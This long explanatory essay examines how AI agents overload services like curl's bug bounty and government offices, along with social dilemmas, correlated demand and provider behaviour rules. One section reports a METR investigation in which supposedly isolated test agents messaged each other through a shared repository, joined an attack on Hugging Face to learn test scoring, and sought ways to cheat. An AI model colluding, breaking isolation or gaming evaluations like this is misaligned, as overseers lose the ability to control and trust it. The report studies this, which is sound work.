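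Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* gives a much longer list of similar cases, covering 50 kinds of interaction, from insurance claims to literary competitions. It grades the evidence for each, and much of that evidence is weaker than the cover-letter study.

### What happened at curl

Almost every phone and computer contains curl, free software for transferring data. A small team maintains it and, until early 2026, paid bounties for reports of security flaws. In 2025, AI made it easy to write reports that looked serious but described no real flaw. LWN, a news site about open-source software, reported that curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, tried several remedies. A form that asked reporters to say whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day, and public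 shaming helped only a little.

The team ended the bounty at the start of February. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April junk was no longer a problem, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. 15% to 16% of them described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as before the flood. Ending the bounty removed the reward for guessing, but better AI tools probably did more to improve quality. Stenberg also asked other projects informally, and maintainers of more than 20, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they had seen similar trends.

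The curl team found useful reports harder to deal with than junk, because it felt obliged to act on them. On one public holiday in May, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours, as many as the project had received over two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. By then, curl was receiving more than one report a day on average. Every report needed checking, and each real flaw also needed a fix and a public advisory. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote of working more than ever and worrying about the rest of the team.

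The project then closed its reporting channel from July 1 to August 3, as announced in Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026). The maintainers rested and caught up on other work, and Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the break was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He also acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited, though it seemed unlikely. In October, the team brought a release forward by a few weeks because of a report of a serious flaw, the first it had rated "high" since 2023. The release also fixed 21 lesser flaws, according to the blog page *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. If the serious flaw had been reported on July 1, the report would have waited a month for the channel to reopen.

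### Spam, or people claiming what is theirs

Some of the additional requests to governments are plainly abusive. Schmitz and colleagues found Brazilians applying for disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. They also found a few organized campaigns to overload an office or challenge voters' registrations. Other requests are honest but wrong. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* (2026) describes people trusting a chatbot's account of the law, which leaves officials to check references that may be irrelevant or invented.

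But most of the 84 cases involve ordinary users acting in good faith, and some of those users have a right to what they ask for. A government that budgets for benefits on the assumption that many eligible people will never apply saves money at their expense. Schmitz and colleagues note that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on historical take-up. If agents persuade everyone eligible to apply, the department will need more money to pay people what the law already promised them.

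A falling success rate is consistent with both situations. Suppose a court used to decide 1,000 claims a year and claimants won 25% of them, or 250. If it now decides 1,500 and they win 20%, or 300, then 50 more people win, but the court also handles 450 more losing claims and everyone may wait longer. In the German state of Saxony, claimants won 21.2% of the suits that social courts decided in 2025, down from 23.4% the year before, according to Medienservice Sachsen. If the number of decided suits rose by more than about 10%, the number of wins went up.

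Many suits also succeed without a court decision. Authorities in Saxony conceded 1,403 further suits in 2025 before a judge ruled, while claimants withdrew 5,643. To learn how much of a surge has merit, a court would need to compare outcomes for claims prepared with and without AI, including suits that ended before a decision.

### What services can do, and who bears the cost

In 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments had explicitly responded to flooding. They introduced AI tools in 25% of all cases, added friction in 17% and redesigned part of the service in 15%. The study did not measure whether these steps worked, so the judgments below about how well they work rest mostly on earlier surges in demand and on reasoning about each method.

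| Response | Speed | Effect | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Fast if the office already takes payments | Fewer requests, but not shorter ones | Hardest on people with little money |
| Closed online channels | Almost immediate | Stops good and bad requests alike | Hardest on people who cannot travel or phone |
| Redesigned services | Often years | Can save effort for both sides | Good, if people without digital access get help |
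| AI processing | Quick for single steps, slow for whole decisions | Could increase capacity greatly | Depends on errors and on access to a human |

A fee reduces demand but does not select the most deserving requests. A $30 fee would deter a tenant who expects to gain $10, which may suit the office, but it would also deter one with a strong claim to $500 who doesn't have $30 this week. Refunding the fee to anyone who wins would help, but the tenant would still have to find the money first. Charging for welfare applications is illegal in many places. A fee makes more sense against bulk requests for public records, since a $5 charge would cost a resident who makes one request a year $5, and a company that sends 10,000 a day $50,000 a day.

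Closing an overloaded channel can restrict access further. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments on a public consultation. This is narrower than closing the consultation, but it can still exclude innocent people who share a blocked address. Newsroom America reports that some US states have made it easier for offices to deny records requests. These laws can obstruct local journalists as easily as data companies.

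Mild measures preserve access but may not achieve much. *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, includes suggested wording that asks people to check that an AI-drafted request reflects what they need. Eichler (2026) reports that the guidance does not change the law and that authorities should apply the same principles however a person wrote the request. People have a reason to make this check if they want a shorter, clearer answer, but not if they want to pressure an office.

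Redesigning a service can reduce the office's work without making the tenant's work harder. In the first cold week of the year, the housing office could let tenants add their names to an existing report about a building's boiler, so that one repair closes 200 complaints. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) recommends this kind of collective solution. The charity's website WhatDoTheyKnow publishes answers to freedom of information requests so that other people don't have to ask again. TNO Vector's *When AI floods government services* suggests that a government could pay some benefits to eligible people automatically, without an application. Judges must examine AI-written submissions carefully, which could lengthen waiting times, so the German judges' association NRV (2026) proposes digital access to the social courts with assistance for claimants. These changes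 require money, cooperation between agencies and often new laws. All the redesigns that Schmitz and colleagues found were small, such as a South Korean service for checking whether a case number is real.

AI can also help an office process requests. Governments in the study used it to analyze large numbers of public comments and to detect fake medical certificates. Nearly all the tools handled only one step, and laws often prevent a computer from making the final decision. An AI system that wrongly rejects one claim in twenty could cause a surge of appeals, because claimants' agents make appealing easy.

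Schmitz and colleagues think flooding is unlikely to cause a severe operational breakdown, because governments can always add friction. The greater danger is that governments will add friction by default, since nothing else is quick enough once a surge has started, and this would fall hardest on the people who most need the service. They therefore recommend that governments identify the most exposed services now, add digital identity checks to them, and find out which responses the law allows. A housing office that begins a redesign only after complaints have doubled may have to charge fees or close its form during the years before the new system is ready.

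## Many loyal agents competing for the same things

If 10,000 tenants' agents try to book a housing office's last 200 repair appointments before Christmas, most will fail even if every agent works perfectly. A better complaint form wouldn't help, because the office would still have the same number of plumbers. Competition can also leave the tenants worse off as a group than they would be without agents. This can happen when each agent gains by taking more of something they all share, or when many agents make the same choice at the same time. In both cases, the users mean no harm and the agents obey them.

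### Why a loyal agent takes more than its share

Suppose ten tenants' agents watch the office's booking site for cancelled repair appointments. Each agent can check once an hour or constantly. An agent that checks constantly gets its user an earlier repair, worth $5, but it slows the site, which costs each of the ten users $1.

| Other agents checking constantly | User whose agent checks hourly | User whose agent checks constantly |
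|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | +$4 |
| 5 | −$5 | −$1 |
| 9 | −$9 | −$5 |

Constant checking leaves a user $4 better off whatever the other agents do, so an agent that serves its user well will choose it. But if all ten agents check constantly, every user loses $5, while nobody loses anything if they all check hourly. This is a social dilemma, in which participants who each do what is best for themselves all end up worse off.

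The dilemma arises only when there are enough agents. If only four users shared the site and all their agents checked constantly, each user would gain $5, lose $4 and come out ahead. With more than five users, everyone would lose money. Behavior that was harmless when few people had agents can therefore become harmful as more people get them, even if the agents stay the same.

### Which agents users would choose

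*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied social dilemmas in groups of up to 256 players. It used three games of 20 rounds, in which each player decides every round whether to cooperate or put itself first. In the public goods game, a player keeps one unit or contributes it to a pool, which the game doubles and divides equally among all players. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit only if at least half the players contribute. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows, such as a forest. If they all show restraint, the forest recovers fully and each player earns 2 units a round, or 40 in total. If they all harvest intensively, each earns 4 units in the first round and nothing in the other 19.

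The researchers asked six language models for strategies that were either "collective" or "exploitative", without defining the words. Each model described its strategies in plain language and then turned them into programs, usually 512 for each attitude. This is similar to a user giving an agent a general instruction and leaving the details to it. The programs take little compute to run in large numbers, but they cannot communicate with one another.

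When every user asked for exploitation, the result depended heavily on the model. In the public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative strategies earned the lowest possible payoff because none of them ever contributed, while DeepSeek R1's still achieved a good result for the group. In the common pool game, only Claude's collective strategies reached the best possible outcome in every group size, and they did so only when all users asked for cooperation. With Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, the outcome was close to the worst possible unless a majority of users asked for cooperation.

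Some failures came from poor coordination. In the collective risk game, GPT-5 Mini's strategies did very badly in groups of 16 or more. Some followed a rota for contributing that the other players had no way of knowing about, then stopped contributing to punish anyone who missed a turn.

Willis and colleagues then let 512 simulated users change agents. After each generation, the 64 most successful users kept their model and attitude. The rest copied other users, favoring those with high payoffs, and occasionally switched at random. The simulation ran 100 times for each game and group size. The table gives the attitude behind the most common choice at the end of the runs. The percentage places the final population's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best possible (100%).

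| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Exploitative in all runs (20%) | Exploitative in all runs (12%) |
| Collective risk | Exploitative in all runs (52%) | Exploitative in all runs (20%) |
| Common pool | Collective in all runs (73%) | Exploitative in all runs (5%) |

The common pool game went differently in small groups partly because a greedy player there soon hurts itself by depleting the stock. Under the game's rules, one intensive harvester cuts the next round's stock by about 16% in a group of four, but by less than 1% in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to contain only cooperators, who then do so well that other users copy them.

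The pressure toward exploitative agents is probably weaker in reality than in the simulation, because real users cannot see each other's payoffs as the simulated users could, and many would stay with a familiar brand. The pressure would be stronger where results are easy to compare, for example if neighbors learn which agent gets repairs booked fastest. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so their rankings matter less than which way users moved. A provider that made its agents hold back for other people's sake could lose users to one that did not, though this doesn't settle whether agents should hold back.

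### Paying an agent to give way

A market could reward agents for giving way. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes two users' agents that want the same lodging for the same date. Normally, the faster agent would get it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the agents bid instead, and that the one that gives way receives compensation to spend on its user's other requests. Suppose the lodging is worth $60 more to one user than the next best option, and $20 more to the other. If the first user pays the second $40 to give way, each is $20 better off than if the second had taken the lodging.

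The same paper proposes separate currencies for agents, partly to protect the rest of the economy. Automated trading is thought to have caused the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and agents that trade and negotiate faster than people can react might cause something similar. The paper also proposes credentials that let agents verify whom they are dealing with, and "mission economies", which are markets that direct agents' work toward a public goal.

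Economists understand auctions well, but the paper reports no experiment with any of these designs. The evidence it cites is more about what could go wrong. In preliminary studies, for example, more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, so people who can afford a better agent might win more often even if everyone has the same amount to spend. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, suggest that platforms could respond by capping how much one user can take or by using priority queues. They did not test these ideas either, but a priority queue would suit the housing office better than an auction because it could give the next appointment to a family without heating instead of to the highest bidder.

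In the example with ten tenants, the office could stop constant checking by charging more than $4 for it. It could also message every waiting agent as soon as an appointment becomes free, so agents gain nothing by checking. But then thousands of agents might arrive in the same second.

### When a million agents act alike

In the earlier example of a million tenants, a tiny correlation between each pair, ρ, raised the standard deviation of daily complaints tenfold. The same applies to agents. If σ² is the variance of one agent's demand, the variance of total demand from N agents is

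Variance = N × σ² × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Each agent contributes σ² to the variance of the total, and each of the N × (N − 1) ordered pairs of agents contributes ρ × σ². A million agents form almost a trillion such pairs, so even a small correlation matters a lot.

If each of a million agents has a 1% chance of acting on a given day, 10,000 act on an average day, and the variance for each agent, σ², is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. If they act independently, the standard deviation of the daily total is the square root of 9,900, or about 100, so a service that can handle 10,500 requests a day will almost never fall short. If the correlation between any two agents, ρ, is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 10,000, as large as the average.

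Normally, a larger population makes demand easier to predict. Correlation removes that advantage.

| Agents | Average requests a day | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 (10% of the average) | 100 (100%) |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | about 10,000 (100%) |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1,000 (0.1%) | about 1,000,000 (100%) |

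Such a correlation can be hard to notice in advance. Suppose that on 99 days out of 100, each agent has a 0.9% chance of acting, and that on the other day a piece of news raises it to 10.9%. The average is still 1% and ρ is still 0.01, but the service receives about 9,000 requests on an ordinary day and 109,000 on the exceptional one. If the exceptional days come at random, an engineer who watches the traffic for a month has a 74% chance of seeing only ordinary days.

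### Where the correlation comes from

Agents can act alike without communicating, and a shared model is only one of the causes. Another is an operator's standard instructions. If a tenants' advice app has every agent send a reminder after seven days, the complaints from one cold Monday will produce a second wave the next Monday. Shared data is a third cause. When a store cuts the price of a television, every agent that tracks its user's purchases has the same reason to ask for a refund. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which herding among trading agents makes an electricity market volatile.

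Traffic surges are easiest to fix when they come from shared schedules. A million agents that all check a site at midnight arrive within seconds, but if each waits a random time of up to an hour, about 278 arrive each second. Random delays do not help when the agents all want the same appointment.

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can concentrate harm on particular people as well as on particular days. Suppose five landlords each use a model that wrongly rejects 10% of good tenants. If the models' errors are independent, all five landlords turn away only one good tenant in 100,000. If they all use the same model and it gives an applicant the same answer each time, all five turn away one in ten.

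*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the similarity that models have by default from the similarity they adopt because it is rewarded. In its experiment, language models were very similar by default, and like people they became more or less similar as the rewards changed. They were extremely good at choosing the same action, but did worse than people when the game rewarded players for choosing differently. Booking a repair or choosing a road usually rewards choosing differently from others.

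### A warning that caused the congestion

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents, all running on the same small GPT model, each commute by one of two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. If p is the share of agents on one road, the average trip takes 60 + 160 × (p − 0.5)² minutes.

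Each day the agents received the same message, which differed between versions of the experiment.

| Daily message | Typical average trip |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes |

Without the warning, nearly every agent changed roads every morning, and the traffic jam moved with them. With it, about 96% stayed on the crowded road, apparently because they expected others to take the empty one. When 47 agents were on one road and 3 on the other, a single agent could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching. Few did, and the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds. Demand no longer swung from day to day, so a service that only looked for sudden surges would have missed the problem.

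The effect was weaker in other models. The warning added about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the original model could reason before answering, the average trip with the warning took 70 to 75 minutes. But agents running on a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. In every version, agents were instructed to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to overthink the choice.

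Ezaki and colleagues did not test populations that mix different models, which might seem the obvious remedy. The physicist Neil Johnson tested such populations in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), using seven agents running on very small models. In each round, each agent either tried to use a shared resource or held back. Populations of diverse models that learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than a simple baseline did when it could serve fewer than about half the agents, and less often when it could serve more.

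This does not show that identical models are safer when resources are scarce, because Johnson's baseline has no correlation by design. Each agent in it acts at random and independently, with a probability that matches the available capacity. Identical agents that learned from experience did worst of all under scarcity, because they could all make the same choice. When ρ is 1, the variance formula reduces to N² × σ², its maximum. The comparison therefore supports independent choices more than it supports any particular mix of models. This fits older research on simple simulated agents. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) recounts that such agents can keep demand near capacity if their strategies are diverse and uncorrelated, while similar reasoning makes demand swing between too much and too little.

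### Agents that were meant to work alone

Agents on separate computers may also find ways to communicate. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking tests and intended to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software repository in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how OpenAI's tests were scored.

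About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and some of their similar behavior did not come from messages between them. Two agents set up personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and METR, which evaluates AI models, believes the second had the idea independently. Agents also often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. METR suggests that copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks may already share much of the context needed to understand them.

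On July 4, a few days before these tests began, agents used the repository so heavily that it failed. The ten tenants' agents could cause the same kind of overload. Some agents in the later tests also gathered information for the group at the risk of failing their own task. A consumer's agent that did this would be putting strangers' agents ahead of its user's request.

These agents all worked for one company, not for separate users. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which led them to look for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. METR also relied heavily on AI to read the long transcripts, and it expects some errors remain. A housing office therefore cannot use the incident to estimate how often tenants' agents will coordinate. But the incident is a good reason not to assume that ρ is zero just because each agent runs separately.

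### People herd too

People can also act alike, as when a rumor that a bank is failing makes thousands of customers withdraw their money on the same day, but they didn't in the road experiment. Ezaki and colleagues had 240 people play in groups of 20, and the average trip took about 62 minutes whether they saw yesterday's travel times or the tip with the warning. Agents in groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, which may explain why the roads stayed balanced. With the warning, 98 of 100 agents followed the tip less than 10% of the time, but only 11 of 120 people did.

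The researchers then put people and agents on the same roads. With 5 agents and 15 people, both groups averaged about 61 minutes. With 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. If agents behaved like this in real traffic, commuters who relied on them would have longer trips, while those who chose their own routes would have shorter ones.

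But the people's result was no better than chance. If 20 commuters each flip a coin, the average trip is also 62 minutes, and with 50 commuters it is 60.8, close to the ideal of 60. A provider could therefore match human performance by having its agents choose at random. It could do even better by assigning half of them to each road, which separate drivers cannot easily arrange. Giving agents different information also helps. When only 5 of 20 agents received the warning and the rest saw travel times, the average trip was 65 minutes, compared with 71 when all of them saw travel times.

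So agents could coordinate better than people, but only if somebody designs them to. The provider must first recognize when its users would do better by choosing differently from one another, and it can arrange turns only among its own users. Sometimes the service receiving the requests is better placed to act. The housing office could prevent a rush for a cancelled appointment by offering it to one tenant's agent at a time, moving to the next if it gets no answer within ten minutes.

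## What an assistant owes to people other than its user

An AI system that acts as its users or developers intend is usually called aligned, but it can still cause problems for other people. For example, an agent that checks the housing office's booking site all day for its user slows the site for everyone else. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) notes that an AI system can be aligned with instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. When an agent's work affects several people, somebody also has to decide which people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values it should be aligned with.

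### Whose interests count in each conflict

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document on how their models should behave. Anthropic released its constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes it as 84 pages long and written primarily for Claude itself. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) is mainly for human readers. OpenAI has since updated it, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* list changes mostly about teenagers and false premises, and none to the rules on third parties.

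| Conflict | Example | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and operator | A tenant asks a housing-advice app about a divorce | The operator may restrict topics, but Claude should tell the user what it can't help with | The operator's restriction takes priority over the user's request |
| User and one other person | A tenant wants a forged signature on a lease | Claude should not harm or deceive third parties for a user | The model should refuse, and may suggest a lawful alternative |
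| User and the public | A tenant's honest complaint adds to a backlog | Claude should weigh harm to society against the benefits of helping | The model should prefer the least disruptive way to do the task |

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, third parties matter mostly when an instruction is unclear. When interpreting a request, a model should consider what third parties would plausibly want and favor steps that are easy to reverse and disrupt non-users little. But it may not adopt goals of its own, and OpenAI specifically rules out enforcing law or morality. If a tenant mentions that the landlord evades taxes, the model should not report the landlord. If a user has trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

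OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that OpenAI does not want its models to pursue it autonomously. If OpenAI trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. Its constitution generally ranks ethics above helpfulness, so Claude can decline a request that is lawful but harmful. Lawfare describes the constitution's values as superseding any other instructions from a user or from Anthropic. The two approaches would lead to the same response to the forged lease and to a single honest complaint. They are more likely to differ when an action is legal, helps the user and harms many other people a little.

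### One answer for everyone who sends a message

A model usually sees only the text of a message, not the person who sent it, and it gives much the same answer to everyone who sends the same text. Anthropic's constitution therefore suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and consider which response would be best across that whole group. Anthropic adds that Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use them to harm others, while other tasks are fine even if most senders mean harm.

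A simple formula captures the idea. Helping is the better policy if

(1 − m) × b > m × d

where m is the malicious share of the people who send this message, b is the average benefit to an honest sender, and d is the average harm that a malicious sender does with the help. As in the formula for expected misuse, d leaves out harm that would have happened anyway. Here m can be much higher than the malicious share of all users, because some messages attract people with bad intentions.

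Suppose 1,000 people ask for a firm letter to a landlord about broken heating, and 200 of them made up the problem. An honest letter is worth $40 to the tenant, and a dishonest one wastes $30 of a landlord's time. Helping everyone produces $32,000 of benefit and $6,000 of harm, so the model should help unless more than about 57% of the senders are lying.

Suppose a million people ask for detailed steps to make a virus spread more easily. All but one are students or researchers, who each gain $100 from the answer. The other is malicious, and the steps give that person an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a pandemic that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion and the total benefit is only about $100 million, so the model should refuse. Helping would be the better policy only if fewer than about one sender in ten million were malicious.

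A model can also give a partial answer. If a general explanation gives the honest senders 90% of the benefit of a full answer and the malicious one a thousandth of the extra chance, it produces $90 million of benefit and $1 million of expected harm. For information with both good and bad uses, OpenAI recommends this kind of answer, which gives neutral facts without detailed instructions or calculations.

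The wording of a request is evidence of who sent it. OpenAI's models should refuse to explain how to get away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, although a thief could use the same list. If 990 shopkeepers and 10 thieves ask the shopkeeper's question, 1% of the senders are malicious. If 100 more thieves learn to phrase it that way, the share rises to 10%. Großmann cites a game-theoretic result by Mattsson and colleagues that no policy can avoid this problem completely. If an AI system can't tell honest users from malicious ones, malicious users will also benefit from any advice that fully helps honest users.

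Nobody has measured m for most messages, so the formula is only as good as the model's guess. The formula also evaluates one message at a time. Großmann gives the example of a small hacking group that encounters unfamiliar software. An AI system explains the software's design, interprets its logs and adapts some existing code. Each answer is acceptable by itself, but together they could make the attack possible. A provider that compares a user's conversations might notice the pattern, but a model that sees only one of them probably won't.

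### When the harm of a request depends on the others

The formula adds up harms that don't depend on each other. One invented complaint wastes $30 of a landlord's time whether ten other people lie that day or ten thousand do. With congestion, however, the harm from one request depends on how many others arrive.

In the simple queue model, an office that can close μ cases a day and receives λ takes an average of 1 / (μ − λ) days per case. A small increase in arrivals raises that average by about 1 / (μ − λ)² days for each extra daily complaint. The delay affects all λ of the other complaints, so the total delay to other people from one more complaint is

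λ / (μ − λ)²

If the office can close 100 cases a day and each day of delay costs a tenant $5, the same honest complaint has very different effects.

| Complaints a day | Total delay to others from one more | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.2 days | $1 |
| 95 | 3.8 days | $19 |
| 99 | 99 days | $495 |

If the complaint is worth $40 to the tenant who files it, filing does more good than harm until the office receives between 96 and 97 complaints a day. The request reads the same whether the office receives 80 complaints a day or 99. Since the tenant is honest, m is zero, and by the formula the assistant should help every time. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem that an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely knows how someone will use its answer or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

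A more considerate model would not solve this. Suppose 150 tenants want to file non-urgent complaints on the same day. The office receives 150 complaints if every agent files and none if they all hold back to spare the office. If each agent files with 60% probability, the office receives about 90, but somebody has to tell the agents that 150 people are waiting. A vague instruction to think of others can make congestion worse, as it did when a warning kept nearly all the simulated commuters on the crowded road.

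The agents also need a way to identify urgent requests, so that a tenant who smells gas does not have to wait because of a random draw.

### Where the missing information could come from

The housing office could publish the length of its complaint queue in a form that agents can read. But this might backfire, because an agent that serves only its user would treat a growing queue as a reason to file sooner. It would be more useful for the office to publish information that matters to the agent's own user. If the office's page shows that an engineer will visit the building on Tuesday, the tenant gains little from another complaint about the same boiler.

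Agents would also need a way to judge whether a signal is true. A company that wants fewer refund claims could permanently post a notice about unusually high demand. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that platforms disclose how they treat agents, and that agents identify their purpose and the person who authorized them. Disclosure would make a false notice easier to expose, although an outsider would still need some evidence of the company's real workload.

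A provider can act on what it sees across its own users. OpenAI already handles most spam and scams at the provider level, because they depend on what people do with text after a model generates it. A provider could also have its agents report gas leaks immediately and spread requests for replacement keys over the week, but the social-dilemma experiments suggest that it may lose customers if it does this alone. Großmann recommends that developers and institutions coordinate directly if agents begin to overwhelm a public submission system.

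Prices could both inform agents and motivate them. If the office charged $1 per complaint at 80 complaints a day and $19 at 95, a loyal agent would file only when the complaint was worth more than the fee to its user, even if the agent knew nothing about the queue. But a $19 charge, like any other fee, would stop some tenants who have strong claims and no money.

A law could bind every provider at once, so none would lose customers by being considerate. Existing law is better suited to a single heavy user than to a crowd. Pattison and colleagues describe a case from 2000 in which a US court ordered an auction aggregator to stop crawling eBay's site, where its crawler generated about 1.5% of daily traffic. If a million people's agents together produced the same traffic, each would account for about a millionth of that traffic, and eBay would have nobody worth suing except perhaps the agents'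 providers.

### Should an agent serve only its user?

One view is that an agent should work for its user as a lawyer works for a client, and that the law should set the limits. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains the duty of loyalty that human agents owe the people they represent. A person sent to buy goods for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000 may not bill the buyer $10,000 and keep the difference. An AI agent would fail this standard if its provider's deal with one seller led it to buy an item for $450 when another seller offered it for $425. Meta's plan to take a cut of its agents' transactions could create such a conflict of interest.

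Loyalty in this sense protects users mainly from the company behind the agent. It does not allow the agent to do everything a user might want, since a principal's authority never overrides the law. Riedl and Desai also criticize computer scientists for neglecting the third parties that agents deal with. In agency law, for example, a third party may need to know whom an agent represents before deciding whether to do business.

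Pattison and colleagues argue for loyal agents from the consumer's side. Agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants give mostly to wealthy people, and could challenge unfair charges on their behalf. They say that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to do so through an agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, by the least restrictive means available. A tenant's agent that dropped a good argument because the court was busy would add to the landlord's advantage, since the landlord's lawyer would not do the same.

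The opposing view is that legal limits are not enough. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that an agent should not do anything that would be illegal for its user. But the law has gaps and ambiguities, and they want agents to follow societal norms and protect users' well-being as well as carry out their intentions. Congestion is one such gap, because each of 5,000 tenants has a legal right to complain even if their combined complaints cause it.

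The strongest objection to this view is that it gives power to a few companies. Suppose a billion people each make one lawful complaint a year through the same model, and the provider trains it to drop the 1% that seem least worthwhile. Ten million complaints would disappear each year without any legislature voting on it, and many of the people affected might never find out. A badly trained model would also repeat the same mistake wherever it is used, whereas an official who wrongly rejects a complaint does so in only one office.

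Yet a company that chooses loyalty to the user still makes such decisions. OpenAI forbids its models to write a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, although a person may often do so legally. And if a provider lets every agent file as often as its user likes, the housing office and the other tenants bear the burden. The concern about power is therefore a better argument against hidden or vague judgments than against narrow rules that everyone can read. A published rule that agents send at most one reminder a week gives a company far less influence than an instruction that agents decide which complaints deserve to be made.

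### The costs that user control leaves to others

Economists can describe the same dispute in terms of who pays. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a user, an agent's provider and a platform, and compares three ways to decide whether the agent may operate the user's account.

If the platform decides whether an agent can access it, it can protect its systems and other people's data. But it can also wait until the user and provider have invested in making the agent work, then threaten to block it unless they give up some of the gains. Because the user and provider expect this, they invest too little. Pattison and colleagues report that US law gives platforms wide discretion to block agents. A preliminary injunction in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity points toward a rule that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform.

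If the user decides, that threat weakens, but the provider does not bear all the costs its agents cause. Suppose it could spend $1 per user on software that spaces out requests, saving each user 50 cents and other people $5. Society would gain $4.50 per user, but the provider could charge each user at most 50 cents for the software, so it would probably not build it. Zhang and Xu conclude that user control can lead to too much load on systems and too little investment in security and privacy.

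Zhang and Xu's third option, certified delegation, protects an agent's access only if the agent meets standards that others can verify. The user must have authorized the agent and be able to revoke its access, and the agent must keep records for audits, collect little data and respect rate limits. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but could still block one that failed the standards. The provider in the example would now spend the $1 if losing access would cost it more. In their simulations, certified delegation can waste less value than either extreme, but they chose the parameters for illustration, so the results don't predict how large the gain would be in practice.

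Certification would help most with agents that each make too many requests, like those that check a booking site constantly. It would help less with the housing office in the first cold week of the year, when 5,000 certified agents could each file one complaint without exceeding their individual limits. To deal with that, the standard would need a rule about the total number of requests, such as requiring agents to delay non-urgent ones when the office declares a backlog.

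### Why good agents can still produce bad results

Großmann's November 2026 paper argues that aligning each agent would not be enough to keep society safe. It says that alignment does not compose, meaning that individually aligned agents may not be aligned as a group, and that even an aligned group can do harm once it interacts with people and institutions. Its examples include agents flooding public comment and application systems.

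Großmann supports the argument with experiments by other researchers. Shen and colleagues built multi-agent organizations from models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The organizations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. De Marzo and colleagues found that pressure to conform could drive a population of agents toward the opposite of the position each would take by default. Großmann concedes that none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so better training might have prevented some of the failures.

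The queue example avoids that weakness because the office falls behind even if every agent is honest, obeys the law and does exactly what its user wants. A more public-spirited agent would be more willing to wait if the office asked, but the office would still have to ask and say which complaints can wait.

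## Coordinated users and single actors behind many accounts

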